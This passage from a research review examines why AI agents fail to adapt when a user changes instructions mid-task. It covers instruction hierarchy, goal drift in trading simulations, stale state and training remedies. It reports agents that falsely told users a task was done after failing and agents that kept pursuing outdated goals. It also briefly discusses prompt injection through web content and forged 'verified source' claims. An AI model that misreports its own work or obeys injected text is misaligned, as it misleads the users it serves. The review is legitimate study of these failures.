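The steepest losses in this experiment are therefore a poor guide to how working agents behave. GitHub's coding agent, for instance, receives a correction as an ordinary user message. The experiment also covered only open models, because companies don't let outsiders insert text into the private reasoning of closed ones. Wu and colleagues saw self-doubt in GPT-5.4 Mini when they turned off its private reasoning and had it reason in its visible answer, but they caution that this does not replace a proper test.

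### Which instruction ranks higher

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) explains that system instructions, which normally come from the developer, usually outrank the user's instructions, and that both outrank anything in third-party content. Under this ranking, an agent has no reason to ignore most updates. If a user asks for directions from downtown and then corrects the starting point to Randyland, both messages have the same rank. The ranking matters only when the two instructions come from different sources, such as a goal in the system prompt and a conflicting message from the user.

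*Inherited Goal Drift* tests such a conflict directly in the trading simulation. The system prompt tells the agent to maximize profit, and a user message immediately afterwards tells it to minimize emissions. The agent then trades for 10 steps without further pressure. Menon and colleagues ran each model ten times and counted a run as following the system prompt if its average drift from the profit goal was below 0.2.

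GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time, and Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often. Both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. The reasoning version of Sonnet followed the system prompt more often than the standard version did.

The researchers conclude that obeying the system prompt has only a limited link to resisting drift in the other tests. If respect for authority made models stick to their goals, the models that obeyed the system prompt should also have drifted least in those tests. The two GPT models fit this pattern, but Qwen3-235B largely obeyed the system prompt here and still readily adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift. Gemini and Sonnet followed the user here but resisted drift better than Qwen in several of the other settings. The study tested only a handful of models, too few to measure the link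 precisely.

Sonnet's results also contradict the idea that the model simply favours whichever instruction came first. The standard version kept its old goal when the researchers edited the system prompt after 15 steps, but it dropped the system prompt's goal when a user message told it to. The instruction in the user message came last, was stated openly and arrived before the agent had bought anything. Any of these differences may explain why Sonnet followed it.

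An agent that follows its system prompt when the user asks for a change hasn't necessarily failed to adapt, either, because the developer may have forbidden that change. A test that counts every ignored update as an error would penalize the agent for respecting that limit.

### When distrust is the right response

Some caution towards updates protects the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. *On Task, Off Track* states that third-party content can supply information for a task but can't by itself authorize a departure from it. If the instruction to start from Randyland had appeared in an advertisement on the map page, the agent would have been right to ignore it and report 60 minutes.

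The reassuring sentence in the experiment by Wu and colleagues says that someone has verified the source of the update, but the model can't check this, and an attacker could write the same sentence. The researchers put the reassurance in the model's reasoning, where attackers normally can't write, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would work on a web page. Still, training models to believe such statements would be a risky way to make them trust updates. It would be safer to deliver updates through a channel that only the user can write to, and to train models to recognize that channel.

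Doubt can also be useful when the update really comes from the user, because people mistype addresses and send messages to the wrong conversation. An agent that asks "Do you want me to replace downtown with Randyland?" has adapted better than one that silently keeps the old route. If the action is expensive or irreversible, asking may also be better than switching at once. An agent gets no credit for such a question in a test where the simulated user can't reply.

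### Telling anchoring from interference

Interference should increase with the number of old values in the context, while anchoring should depend on how committed the model already is to the first goal and on where the update comes from.

Suppose that "downtown" appears five times in the histories of two agents. One has only read descriptions of the map page, while the other has calculated a difference of 60 minutes and reported it to the user. If the histories are otherwise similar in length and content, interference should affect both agents about equally, but commitment should make the second fail more often. Five more descriptions of the same page would add old values but little commitment, so they should do harm mainly through interference.

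Another test is to deliver the same correction, with the same wording and position, as a user message, in a tool's output or in the middle of the model's reasoning. A model that merely confuses old and new values should do about equally well in each case. A model that treats the update as unreliable or follows a ranking of instructions should do best with the user message. A model that favors its own earlier answer might fail to adopt the update in all three cases.

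The existing evidence is mixed by this standard. Models respond differently to user messages than to insertions into their reasoning, which supports a role for doubt, at least in open models. They also change their answers less often when they can see their first answer, which supports some role for commitment. But the growing harm from repeated rejected proposals depends on how much irrelevant content the conversation contains, as we would expect if interference were the cause. The evidence on the timing of updates is inconclusive, because the strongest agents did better with late updates in InterruptBench and worse in SWE-Shift.

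## The view that agents fail to bring the environment into line

According to the reconciliation view, an agent can accept an update and adopt the new goal but still fail because it doesn't correct its earlier work. For example, it may leave the old starting point in the map's "From" field.

### What can go wrong

Suppose an agent is organizing a visit to a conference on 10 May. It has booked a hotel and reserved a table for dinner with a colleague. The user then writes that the conference has moved to 17 May. The agent might leave the dinner reservation as it is for any of three reasons:

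- It doesn't know the state. A summary of the history has dropped the reservation, and the agent doesn't check the restaurant's website.
- It doesn't infer what the update has made wrong. The agent remembers the dinner but doesn't realize that it now falls in the wrong week.
- It doesn't carry out the repair. The agent notes that the dinner is on the wrong date but never changes it.

Each of these failures needs a different remedy. Checking the website helps an agent that has forgotten the reservation, but not one that sees the reservation and doesn't connect it with the conference. An agent that sees the problem but holds back may only need permission to act.

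Agents often have no separate record of the state. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue in *Belief-State Engine* that a model given only the raw history must infer the hidden state from the text again at every call.

### Old shares left unsold

The most direct evidence on this view comes from the trading simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Most newer models that took over GPT-4o-mini's run after a 32-step first phase put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones.

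Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had already measured this failure separately, as drift through inaction. Let ψ be the share of the final portfolio that consists of stocks suited to the old goal, with ψ_e for the test run and ψ_b for a baseline run that never had the old goal. Then

drift through inaction = ψ_e − ψ_b if ψ_e > ψ_b, and 0 otherwise.

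Drift through actions doesn't count shares that the agent keeps, so an agent can get a perfect score for its actions without selling anything. Suppose it invests $10 million a quarter, in oil stocks for 30 quarters and then in low-emission stocks for 10, and keeps all the oil stocks. If prices don't change and the baseline agent never buys oil stocks, drift through actions is zero. But oil stocks make up $300 million of the $400 million portfolio, so drift through inaction is 0.75.

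Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through actions. Without added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost no drift through actions, while its drift through inaction rose with the length of the first phase. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents may share a human tendency to treat action and inaction differently.

The scores are weak evidence for such a tendency because the two measures have different starting points. At the switch, more than 95% of the portfolio suited the old goal, so an agent that left the portfolio unchanged was bound to score badly on inaction.

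The rise with length may also be mostly arithmetic. If an agent invests the same amount every quarter and never sells, old stocks make up 17% of its final portfolio (2/12) after a first phase of 2 quarters and 86% (64/74) after one of 64, even though the agent behaves the same way in both cases. This may also partly explain why Menon and colleagues measured more drift after a 32-step first phase than after a 16-step one.

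### Seeing the problem and not fixing it

The trading agents could easily check what they owned with a tool that listed every holding and its emissions. Arike and colleagues give an example from the second phase, when the agent should have been minimizing emissions. The agent calls the tool and learns that about 56% of its investments are in high-emission companies. It sorts them into moderate and heavy emitters, puts half of its available budget into low-emission stocks, tries to buy two oil stocks that aren't on offer, and finishes the quarter without selling anything.

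This agent had information about the state, but it was under investor pressure and inclined to buy more oil, so it may not have fully adopted the new goal either.

A run by Qwen3-235B in *Inherited Goal Drift* is a clearer example. Three steps after the switch to profit, the model states the new goal correctly. It calls two of its old renewable-energy stocks "severe underperformers" and prime candidates for sale, but keeps them because it has "no explicit sell orders or signals from the system".

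Qwen's excuse suggests the instructions may have been unclear. They said the whole budget, including earlier investments "that can be sold if no longer optimal", should go to stocks suited to the current phase. This describes the portfolio the agent should end up with without directly ordering it to sell, but it is hard to read as permission to keep poor investments. The older study's instructions explicitly told agents to sell stocks with comparatively high emissions in the second phase, and Haiku still kept many of them.

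Menon and colleagues tested how much clarity matters by having models take over GPT-4o-mini's drifted run with and without the sentence about existing investments. GPT-5-mini improved the most, struggling to follow the goal perfectly without the sentence but doing so consistently with it. Most other models drifted about as much or slightly less with the sentence, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more.

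So unclear instructions can explain some of the unsold shares, but probably not most of them. The goal never changed in this test, and the runs where the goal did change already included the sentence.

A bigger problem for the reconciliation view is that when Arike's team cleared the agents' history but left their portfolios in place, drift no longer rose with the length of the first phase. If the agents had kept their old shares, drift through inaction should have risen for the arithmetical reason above, so they probably sold most of them. Agents could evidently bring a large portfolio into line once the record of how they had built it was removed.

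One explanation is that the history had led the agents to keep buying without selling, which would be a form of action continuation. Another is that an agent with no memory of its portfolio has to look it up, and then sees which holdings it needs to sell. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Working out the state from a log

An agent that can't look at the environment has to reconstruct its state from a record of what happened. Guo and colleagues tested this with simulated logs from a warehouse and a software-release system. Sixteen slots each hold one item, such as a parcel. Each operation in the log lists two, three or four slots and moves the item in each to the next slot listed, with the last item going to the first slot. The model gets the starting contents, the rules and the complete log, but no tools. It must ignore operations that were aborted or run only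 in a sandbox, a test copy of the system. After 2,048 operations, it has to name the item in one slot.

A version with four slots and four operations is easy to do by hand:

| Operation | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D |
| Cycle 1, 2, 3 (committed) | C | A | B | D |
| Cycle 3, 4 (committed) | C | A | D | B |
| Cycle 4, 2 (sandbox only) | C | A | D | B |
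| Cycle 4, 1 (committed) | B | A | D | C |

Slot 1 ends up with B. It is quicker to work backwards and follow only that slot. Slot 1 got its item from slot 4, which got it from slot 3, which got it from slot 2, where B started. A model that mistakenly counts the sandbox operation gets A.

On the full logs, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a list of the final contents, so they could use the state once they had it.

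Nine of Opus's 22 failures reached the output limit of 128,000 tokens without an answer. Of the 31 runs it finished, Opus got 18 right, or 58%. It traced the slot backwards in all 31, but in six of the nine unfinished runs it had started to simulate all sixteen slots from the beginning. Part of Opus's poor score therefore comes from choosing a slow method.

In the other 13 failures, the answer was always an item that had been in the slot earlier. This is only weak evidence of interference, because there are only sixteen items and a slot's contents change hundreds of times, so almost any wrong answer will be an item that was there before.

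A very small error rate is enough to explain the wrong answers. In one failed run, Opus correctly traced the 210 most recent moves, going back through about 1,530 lines of the log, and then misread one cycle. At that number of moves per line, a complete trace has about 280 moves. If a model misreads one move in 500, it gets all 280 right with probability 0.998^280, or about 57%. That is close to Opus's result, and the explanation doesn't require any special tendency to favor old states.

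Regular checkpoints might help. Sol failed all four logs in a pilot test, but it solved all four when the researchers inserted an accurate list of the contents before the last 512 operations. It also solved all four when they removed the operations that didn't affect the answer, which suggests that much of the difficulty is picking out the relevant lines.

In another test, some operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them, much as a web page may take time to show a new route after a click. Opus solved 12 of 17 such logs, and 16 of 17 when each effect appeared on the line where it happened. With so few logs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

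A working agent seldom needs to do this, because it can usually open the page or list the files. The perfect scores when the final contents were provided suggest that looking would have solved the problem. The logs better represent cases where the agent can't look, such as when it must work out which of many orders and cancellations a supplier has already processed.

### Consequences that nobody states

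Even an agent that has correct information about the state must work out which parts an update affects. Chao and colleagues tested this ability with the 400 scenarios in STALE, where the user only implies that something has changed. They placed each one in a history of up to 150,000 tokens.

In some of the changes, the new information concerns the same detail as the old. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, the new information affects a different detail, as when a broken leg rules out cycling to work.

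Each scenario comes with three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds. Another assumes it does, for example by asking for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as one for a commuting plan, that a model can answer well only if it accounts for the change. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 96% of the time.

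The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the models, first for changes to the same detail and then for knock-on effects.

| Model | Direct question | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 4% | 39% / 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score in the May 2026 test, at 55%. When asked directly, it recognized far fewer knock-on effects than changes to the same detail, which points to a failure of inference. It did even worse on ordinary requests, so it didn't always use what it could recognize when asked. But recognizing a change isn't necessary for acting on it. GPT-5.4 handled 17% of the ordinary requests well after a knock-on change but answered only 9% of the direct questions correctly.

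Some of the knock-on cases are debatable. In one, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later reports finding a bark scorpion in a boot after a spell of dry heat. The model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user might be on holiday, and a careful assistant would ask, so a low score on such cases partly measures caution about drawing conclusions from limited evidence.

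To improve the results, the team built CUPMem, a memory system that checks which stored facts each new message affects and immediately marks them as outdated. With it, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 9% to 68%. The model scored about 90% on direct questions, but on ordinary requests it scored only 32% for changes to the same detail and 43% for knock-on effects. Marking a fact as outdated evidently doesn't ensure that the model will plan around the change.

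Strong models can do better when someone spells out the dependencies. In a small pilot, Guo and colleagues gave models a description of a software project with 16 tools, 18 files and two branches. Some of the saved results were out of date because a file they relied on, directly or through another result, had changed. The models had to find the smallest set of tools to run again. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found it in all six scenarios, even when working from the full history.

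This test has only six scenarios, but its task is closer to reconciliation than anything in STALE, and the models made no mistakes. The dependencies in an agent's own work probably fall between the two tests in difficulty. Nobody tells an agent that a new starting point makes the old driving time wrong, but working that out is much easier than inferring from a scorpion that someone has moved.

### Agents that don't look

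An agent that can inspect its environment doesn't always do so. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, gave agents a simulated calendar, task list and mail program. After an agent completed a task successfully, one detail of the program changed without notice, and the agent received a second task of the same kind.

In one example, the name of the calendar's field for participants changes from "attendees" to "guests". If the agent uses the old name, the calendar accepts the request but ignores the field, and stores an event with no participants. The agent can discover this by reading the stored event.

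Other changes reverse the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. When the documentation didn't explain the meaning, agents without experience had to rely on their own assumptions and succeeded in 63% of tasks. Agents with experience of the current version succeeded in 100%, and agents with outdated experience in 23%.

Outdated experience lowered agents' success rates even when the documentation was complete. Under that condition, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience, the agent ended by telling the user that the task was done.

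The main problem was that experienced agents stopped checking. At most 6% of them searched the documentation before making their first change, whether or not their experience was still valid. Some ignored a new definition that was already in front of them. One model noticed that a field was missing from the current definition and used the field anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." When agents read back the stored result after using the old form, they corrected the error in 94 of 97 runs.

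These results fit the idea that agents act from memory without checking the actual environment. But the user never changed an instruction in these tests, and the agents failed by making new mistakes rather than leaving old ones uncorrected.

Action continuation also explains much of the behaviour. Success with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten, as expected if agents were copying an increasingly strong pattern. Agents also copied good habits. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own first task with a written record that included a check of the stored result, success rose from 46% to 88%. Experiments with a prefilled history therefore need to control for whether the history contains such checks.

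Telling agents that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%, but the notice didn't say what had changed, as a user's update normally does. Telling agents to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch raised success to 91% with complete documentation, and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation. However, agents then needed more than twice as many calls to the model as they did with valid experience.

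In a further test, the service returned the stored result to the agent after every change, which raised success from 45% to 79%. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong result and made no further change, much as Qwen had picked out stocks to sell and then kept them.

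## The view that the cause is not adaptation itself

The explanations so far all assume that agents fail because their instructions changed. A sceptic would look for simpler causes, such as a message too vague for anyone to follow, a final task that was too hard even without the change, or an agent that ran out of tool calls. Another possibility is that agents do adapt poorly, but because their training never prepared them for changing instructions.

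### Unclear requests

A user who changes one detail rarely says which other details still hold. Suppose someone asks for a quiet restaurant for six on Friday and then writes "make it Saturday lunch instead". The party may still be six, or the lunch may be with different people. An agent that guesses wrong has misunderstood the user rather than persisted with the old instruction.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, make the fullest case for this view. They study the problem that Laban and colleagues described, in which models do much worse when a task arrives in pieces. They split performance into two parts:

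P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) · P(I | C),

where C is the conversation so far, I is something the user might mean and R is the response. P(R | I) describes how the model carries out a request it has understood, and P(I | C) how it infers the request from the conversation. They argue that only inference suffers in long conversations. Users leave things out, several meanings fit the same words, and the model assumes whatever an average user would mean. A bigger model would only get better at guessing what the average user means, so they conclude that neither scale nor better training alone can close the gap.

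Their remedy is a mediator, a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant then answers the rewritten request without seeing the conversation. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests. Five examples per type of task were enough.

The table shows average scores over programming, database, tool-use and mathematics tasks.

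| Model | Whole request at once | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87 | 54 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91 | 49 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 95 | 61 | 82 |

The mediator recovered more than half of the loss for every model. Two other aids, a summary of the conversation and a memory system that stores facts about the user, raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only one to three points, so remembering the facts doesn't seem to be the main difficulty.

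But the mediator's success also counts against the theory. The mediator is itself a language model working from the same conversation, so the conversation must have contained most of what it needed. It is instructed to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies, and the assistant never sees its own earlier answers. These measures would help just as much if the assistant had been anchoring on its guesses, copying them or confusing old values with new ones.

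The wording of the pieces doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Laban and colleagues found that models lose little performance when all the pieces come in one message. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports the same for questions that require combining several facts, where the largest model of each family kept 94.3% of its performance. In Huang and colleagues' test, removing the model's earlier replies also helped, although the user's messages were still as fragmentary.

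Liu, Zhu and colleagues could answer that a fragment becomes ambiguous only after the model has replied. If the model assumes a price and the user then mentions something else, the model may take the user's silence about the price as approval. This is plausible, but it makes their explanation hard to tell apart from anchoring.

Their simulated users also only add information and never take anything back, so tests with clear changes are more relevant here. Chen and colleagues required every proposed change to specify exactly what it replaced, and accepted changes still lowered accuracy. But some of their conversations are strange. In one, the user says that a chef bought four bags of onions, suggests two instead and asks, "Does this alternative make sense?" People don't usually propose changes to a past purchase, which may explain some of the models' confusion.

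### Clear revisions before the work begins

*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates reading a revised request from adapting to one mid-task, because its coding agents read the whole request history before they touched any code. The study used five tasks from real software projects, each with several histories that ended in the same requirements. One history stated the requirements directly. Others repeated them, split them over several messages, replaced an earlier rule or cancelled a temporary one. Two reviewers independently worked out the final requirements from each history and got all of them right, so the requests were clear enough for people.

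On average, the revisions barely affected the success rate. Agents succeeded in 78.8% of runs with the direct request and 78.7% with the other four histories. The rate was 81.1% when a rule was replaced and 80.3% when one was cancelled. With only five tasks, these averages are imprecise, but they don't suggest that an outdated requirement in the text is enough to mislead an agent that hasn't started work.

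Wu, Wang and colleagues put more weight on another result. In 100 sets of runs, an agent succeeded when given the request directly and also had a valid result for each of the other four histories. In 35 of these sets, it failed with at least one of those four histories. The researchers conclude that an agent's success can depend on how a request reached its final form.

Chance could produce much the same figure. If an agent that succeeded once had a 10% chance of failing each time it tried again, four more attempts would include at least one failure 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). The study has no baseline in which agents received the direct request four more times, which would be the proper comparison. Repeating the requirements also accounted for the most failures, 19, while replacing a rule accounted for only 8. The 35 failures are therefore poor evidence that agents have trouble with revisions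 in particular.

### Unclear instructions about existing work

Instructions can also be unclear about what the agent should do with work it has already done. In the trading simulation, the sentence about existing investments made GPT-5-mini follow its goal consistently but made little difference to most other models.

So GPT-5-mini's apparent drift was largely a problem with the instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* also raises the possibility that a model may interpret an ambiguous goal in whichever way suits its existing preferences. In that case, the model would still have those preferences even if clearer wording removed the ambiguity.

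### Task difficulty

An agent that can't do the final task will fail it however well it adapts. Comparing each agent with a full-information baseline addresses the simplest form of this objection, but InterruptBench has no such baseline.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the revised tasks were harder than the originals by giving models each task in a single message. They scored 91.7% on the original tasks and 90.9% on the revised ones, so the revised tasks were only slightly harder.

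Difficulty may still make a change in instructions more damaging. Tack and colleagues tested this with GPT 5.5 on database questions from BIRD-SQL, which come with optional hints that supply specialist knowledge. Withholding the hint, which makes the same question harder, lowered accuracy by 3.6% when the question came in one message and by 9.0% when it came at the end of a conversation with changing instructions.

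These are relative losses. Combined with the model's scores in the main experiment, they imply roughly the following numbers of correct answers out of 100:

| | With hint | Without hint | Lost without hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in one message | 83 | 80 | 3 |
| Changing conversation | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| Lost through the changing conversation | 5 | 9 | |

Withholding the hint leads to seven fewer correct answers in the changing conversation. If difficulty and change acted separately, the drop would be about three in either setting. The larger drop suggests that each problem makes the other worse. A model that has to work out which conditions still apply may have less capacity left for a hard query, or a hard query may give the model more chances to include an outdated condition by mistake.

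The evidence for this is weak. The interaction amounts to four questions out of 100, for one model on one dataset, and could easily be chance. Besides making the question easier, the hint may also remind the model which conditions matter, because it concerns the final question.

Another result from Tack and colleagues also supports this view. GPT 5.4 and its two smaller versions, mini and nano, did almost equally well on GSM8K in a single message, but nano's score fell much more than the other two in the changing conversation. The single-message test was apparently too easy to show that nano had less spare ability.

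If the interaction is real, subtracting a full-information baseline doesn't completely remove the effect of difficulty. A loss of 15 points on hard software tasks and 5 on easy ones could come from the same weakness in adapting. So raw losses wouldn't show that agents adapt worse in one field than in another.

### Running out of tool calls

The most dramatic result in Tack and colleagues' study is GPT 5.1's fall from 72% to 0% on SWE-Bench Verified. The agent could make up to 100 tool calls after each user message. It often used them all up, and fewer than four of every 100 calls ran code, ran tests or applied edits. The rest went on searching and reading files. (Tack and colleagues count the command sed as searching, although programmers also use it to edit files, so they may have missed some edits.)

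A score of zero is weak evidence that the agent misunderstood the update, because an agent that knows what the user wants still fails if it never gets as far as writing the repair. It would also be surprising if misunderstanding alone caused a complete collapse, since GPT 5.1 still correctly answered 59% of database questions and 87% of mathematics problems after two switches of task. On the software tasks, it scored 50% after two additions and 62% after two revisions, and fell to zero only when the conversation included switches.

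Tack and colleagues also raised the limit from 100 calls to 200 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, because these models reached 100 more often. With the higher limit, DeepSeek did as well with the changes as without them, while Kimi still did somewhat worse. We can't tell from these results how GPT 5.1 would have done with 200 calls.

SpecPath includes a test of this kind, with time as the limit. Wu, Wang and colleagues reran 41 attempts that had run out of time after 20 minutes, this time with a 40-minute limit. Of the 32 reruns with a valid result, 26 succeeded. Some might have succeeded on a second try without the extra time, but the result suggests that many agents that run out of time can do the task.

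Still, the limit may be exposing a real weakness. An agent that explores the whole project again after every message adapts inefficiently, and its users pay for the extra calls. Tack and colleagues suggest that the growing record of earlier searches distracts the agent. Testing this would require comparing how many calls the agent needs for the final task with and without the earlier conversation, under a limit high enough that the agent rarely reaches it.

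### Training on fixed tasks

Tack and colleagues cautiously suggest that models adapt poorly because training mostly teaches them to use the context they are given to reach the correct answer. In a typical training problem, every fact in the prompt is true and most are relevant. Such training does little to teach a model that a later sentence can cancel an earlier one.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) argue in *Found in Conversation* that standard training rewards the next reply rather than the outcome of the whole conversation. If so, a model gets more reward for a plausible guess than for a question. Liu, Zhu and colleagues likewise describe early guessing as a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasion.

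These arguments are inferences, since none of these researchers examined the training data of the commercial models they discuss. The developers may well have included examples of instructions changing mid-task. Experiments that train a model differently and measure the effect provide more direct evidence.

Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems in which the user's request changed. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. After fewer than 50 training steps, accuracy rose from 64% to 76% in conversations where the request changed and from 94% to 95% on single messages, so the gap shrank from 30 points to 19. However, the same procedure produced both the training and test conversations, so the model may have partly learned that procedure's stock phrases and typical structure.

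Chen, Wu and Leskovec got larger gains on tasks that arrive in pieces. They first trained models to wait or ask when information was missing. They then used a method called self-distillation, in which a model learns from another copy of itself. The teacher copy sees all the facts in one message, while the student sees them spread over a conversation. For each token of the final answer, training reduces the difference between the student's probabilities p and the teacher's probabilities q, measured as

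JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2.

This is zero when the two agree exactly. The teacher has no knowledge that the student lacks, so the student can only learn to use its existing ability in a conversation.

The method closed 75% to 100% of the gap on mathematics problems in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, rose from 45% to 72%, which matches its original score when it had all the facts in one message. The stage that taught it to wait brought it only to 56% on its own. These results contradict the claim by Liu, Zhu and colleagues that better training can't close the gap, at least for this kind of task.

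The simulated user in the main test never changed anything. In a small additional test, the user gave false values and later corrected them, and the trained Llama model did about as well as it did on the same problems without corrections. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one model.

### Training on accepted and rejected changes

Chen and colleagues applied self-distillation to actual changes of mind. The teacher copy is given the revised task if the user accepts a proposed change, and the original task if the user rejects it. The student is given the whole conversation and has to work out which version applies. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, averaged over four small models and all types of conversation.

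The average hides where the gains came from.

| Conversation | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 46.1% | 59.4% | 13.3 |
| Clarifying questions | 42.7% | 55.6% | 12.8 |
| Change accepted | 41.0% | 50.9% | 10.0 |
| Change rejected | 31.5% | 38.6% | 7.1 |

The models improved most in conversations where the user changed nothing. The gap between uninterrupted conversations and those with an accepted change grew from 5.1 to 8.5 points, and the gap for a rejected change grew from 14.6 to 20.9. On mathematics problems with a rejected change, Qwen3-8B fell from 38% to 23%. So the training made these models better at conversations in general, but no less sensitive to changes.

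Some of the general improvement may have nothing to do with following the user. The gain was largest, at 21 points, in tasks where the answer must be a correctly formatted function call. In similar tasks, Chen, Wu and Leskovec found that two of their models often broke the required format before training. After training, both models did better than they originally had with the whole request in one message. The researchers attribute this to the models having learned the format.

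Training can also reduce a weakness that it didn't cause. Even if training on fixed tasks is the cause, the other explanations could still be right, because that training could make a model give old values too much weight, copy its earlier actions or stick to its first guess.

### Which results hold up

Hard problems, tool limits and long conversations can't explain the losses on GSM8K in Tack and colleagues' study. However, most of the loss came from conversations with switches, where the user leaves much unsaid, so unclear requests remain a serious alternative explanation for that part.

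The much larger losses in IntentFlux and the modest loss from accepted changes in Chen and colleagues' single-message test also hold up against the difficulty objection.

The zeros on SWE-Bench aren't reliable evidence of poor adaptation, at least for GPT 5.1, and shouldn't count towards an average loss. The failure rates in InterruptBench and SWE-Shift can't be read as rates of failed adaptation either, because neither test measures how often the agent could have done the final task if it had been given that task from the start.

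## Whether the agent knows the new goal when it fails, and whether reasoning helps

The sceptic's objections don't explain all of the losses, so agents do have trouble adapting. One way to locate the trouble is to ask a failing agent what the user now wants. If it can't say, it has lost track of the request, but if it answers correctly, it goes wrong later, when it turns the goal into actions or deals with its earlier work.

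A correct statement of the new goal doesn't rule out interference from the old one. In the trip to Carnegie Mellon, an agent could correctly tell the user that the trip starts from Randyland and still type "downtown" ten steps later, because it has to look up the address again each time it needs it.

The explanations still lead to different expectations:

| If the cause is | A failing agent's account of the goal | Restating the correct goal | Reasoning before acting |
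|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Sometimes contains an old value | Helps, but less when there are many old values | Helps if the model finds the current value and writes it down |
| Action continuation | Usually right | Helps little | Helps by breaking the pattern |
| Anchoring or distrust | Mentions the update but may reject it | Helps if it removes the doubt | May hurt by giving the doubt more room |
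| Failed reconciliation | Right | Helps little unless it also says what to repair | Helps if the agent works out what the update has made wrong |
| An unclear request | A wrong guess | Helps fully | Helps little, because information is missing |
| A task that is too hard | Right | Doesn't help | Helps equally with and without a change |

These are tendencies rather than strict predictions, and several causes can act at once.

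### Asking for the current goal

Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 what the user currently wanted at the end of every turn in conversations built from GSM8K problems, and a separate model compared each reply with the true intent. The table shows the results next to GPT 5.1's accuracy on the final problem, which was 98% when it saw the problem in a single message.

| Change | Goal right, one change | Goal right, two changes | Final answer right, two changes |
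|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Revision | 98% | 96% | 96.5% |
| Switch | 89% | 82% | 87% |

GPT 5.1 almost always identified the goal after additions and revisions, and it solved nearly all of those problems. It did both less often after switches. This suggests that much of the drop in performance after switches comes from losing track of the request, as we would expect if the user's short messages leave out too much.

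The totals don't show whether the model failed in the same conversations in which it lost track of the goal. After two switches, it described the goal wrongly 18% of the time and answered wrongly 13% of the time. These figures probably aren't exactly comparable, because the first seems to cover every turn and the second covers only the last. Even if both covered the same final turns, anywhere from none to all of the wrong answers could come from conversations with a wrong description. At least 5% of all answers would then be right despite a wrong description, so the judge may have rejected some descriptions that were good enough to solve the problem.

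The user in these conversations always announces the change. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Oracle Communication* that real users often don't. They built a test in which the goal can shift silently, sometimes because the agent's own question makes the user reconsider. The agent can find out by asking, but each question uses up some of the user's limited patience. An agent that can't state the current goal after a silent shift hasn't been told it, so it hasn't forgotten or overruled it.

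### Giving the agent the correct goal

Restating the current goal removes the model's need to keep track of it. Tack and colleagues tested this with GPT 5.5 on database questions from BIRD-SQL, adding a reminder to every user message after the first. One version told the model to list the applicable conditions before answering. The other stated the current goal and all the conditions. After two goal switches, the full restatement raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the model got everything in a single message. Having the model list the conditions itself also helped, though apparently by less.

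Switching goals had lowered performance by 15 points, and restating the new goal recovered 10 of them. This does not necessarily mean that two-thirds of the loss came from not knowing the goal and one-third from failing to act on it.

The sample is too small for such a precise division. With 100 questions, each percentage point is one question, and the difference that remained after the restatement is five questions, which chance could easily produce.

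A more serious problem is that the restatement both gives the model the goal and puts a fresh copy of the goal and every condition at the end of the context. That copy could help even a model that already knew the goal, by making the current details easier to find than the outdated ones.

The simplified model of attention from earlier shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the odds of using the current value rather than an old one are r to 1. If the restatement adds a second copy of the current value that scores as highly as the first, the odds double to 2r to 1, and the chance of an error falls

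from 1/(1 + r) to 1/(1 + 2r).

With r = 9, errors fall from 10% to about 5%. An agent whose only problem is interference would therefore recover about half of its loss, which is close to the recovery measured in restated-goal tests.

The five points that the model didn't recover are just as hard to interpret. Interference can continue after a restatement. Two Llama models still got about a third of Guo and colleagues' questions wrong when the current value was restated. Tack and colleagues also restated the goal at every turn, which may have improved the model's earlier answers and so left fewer wrong guesses in the history.

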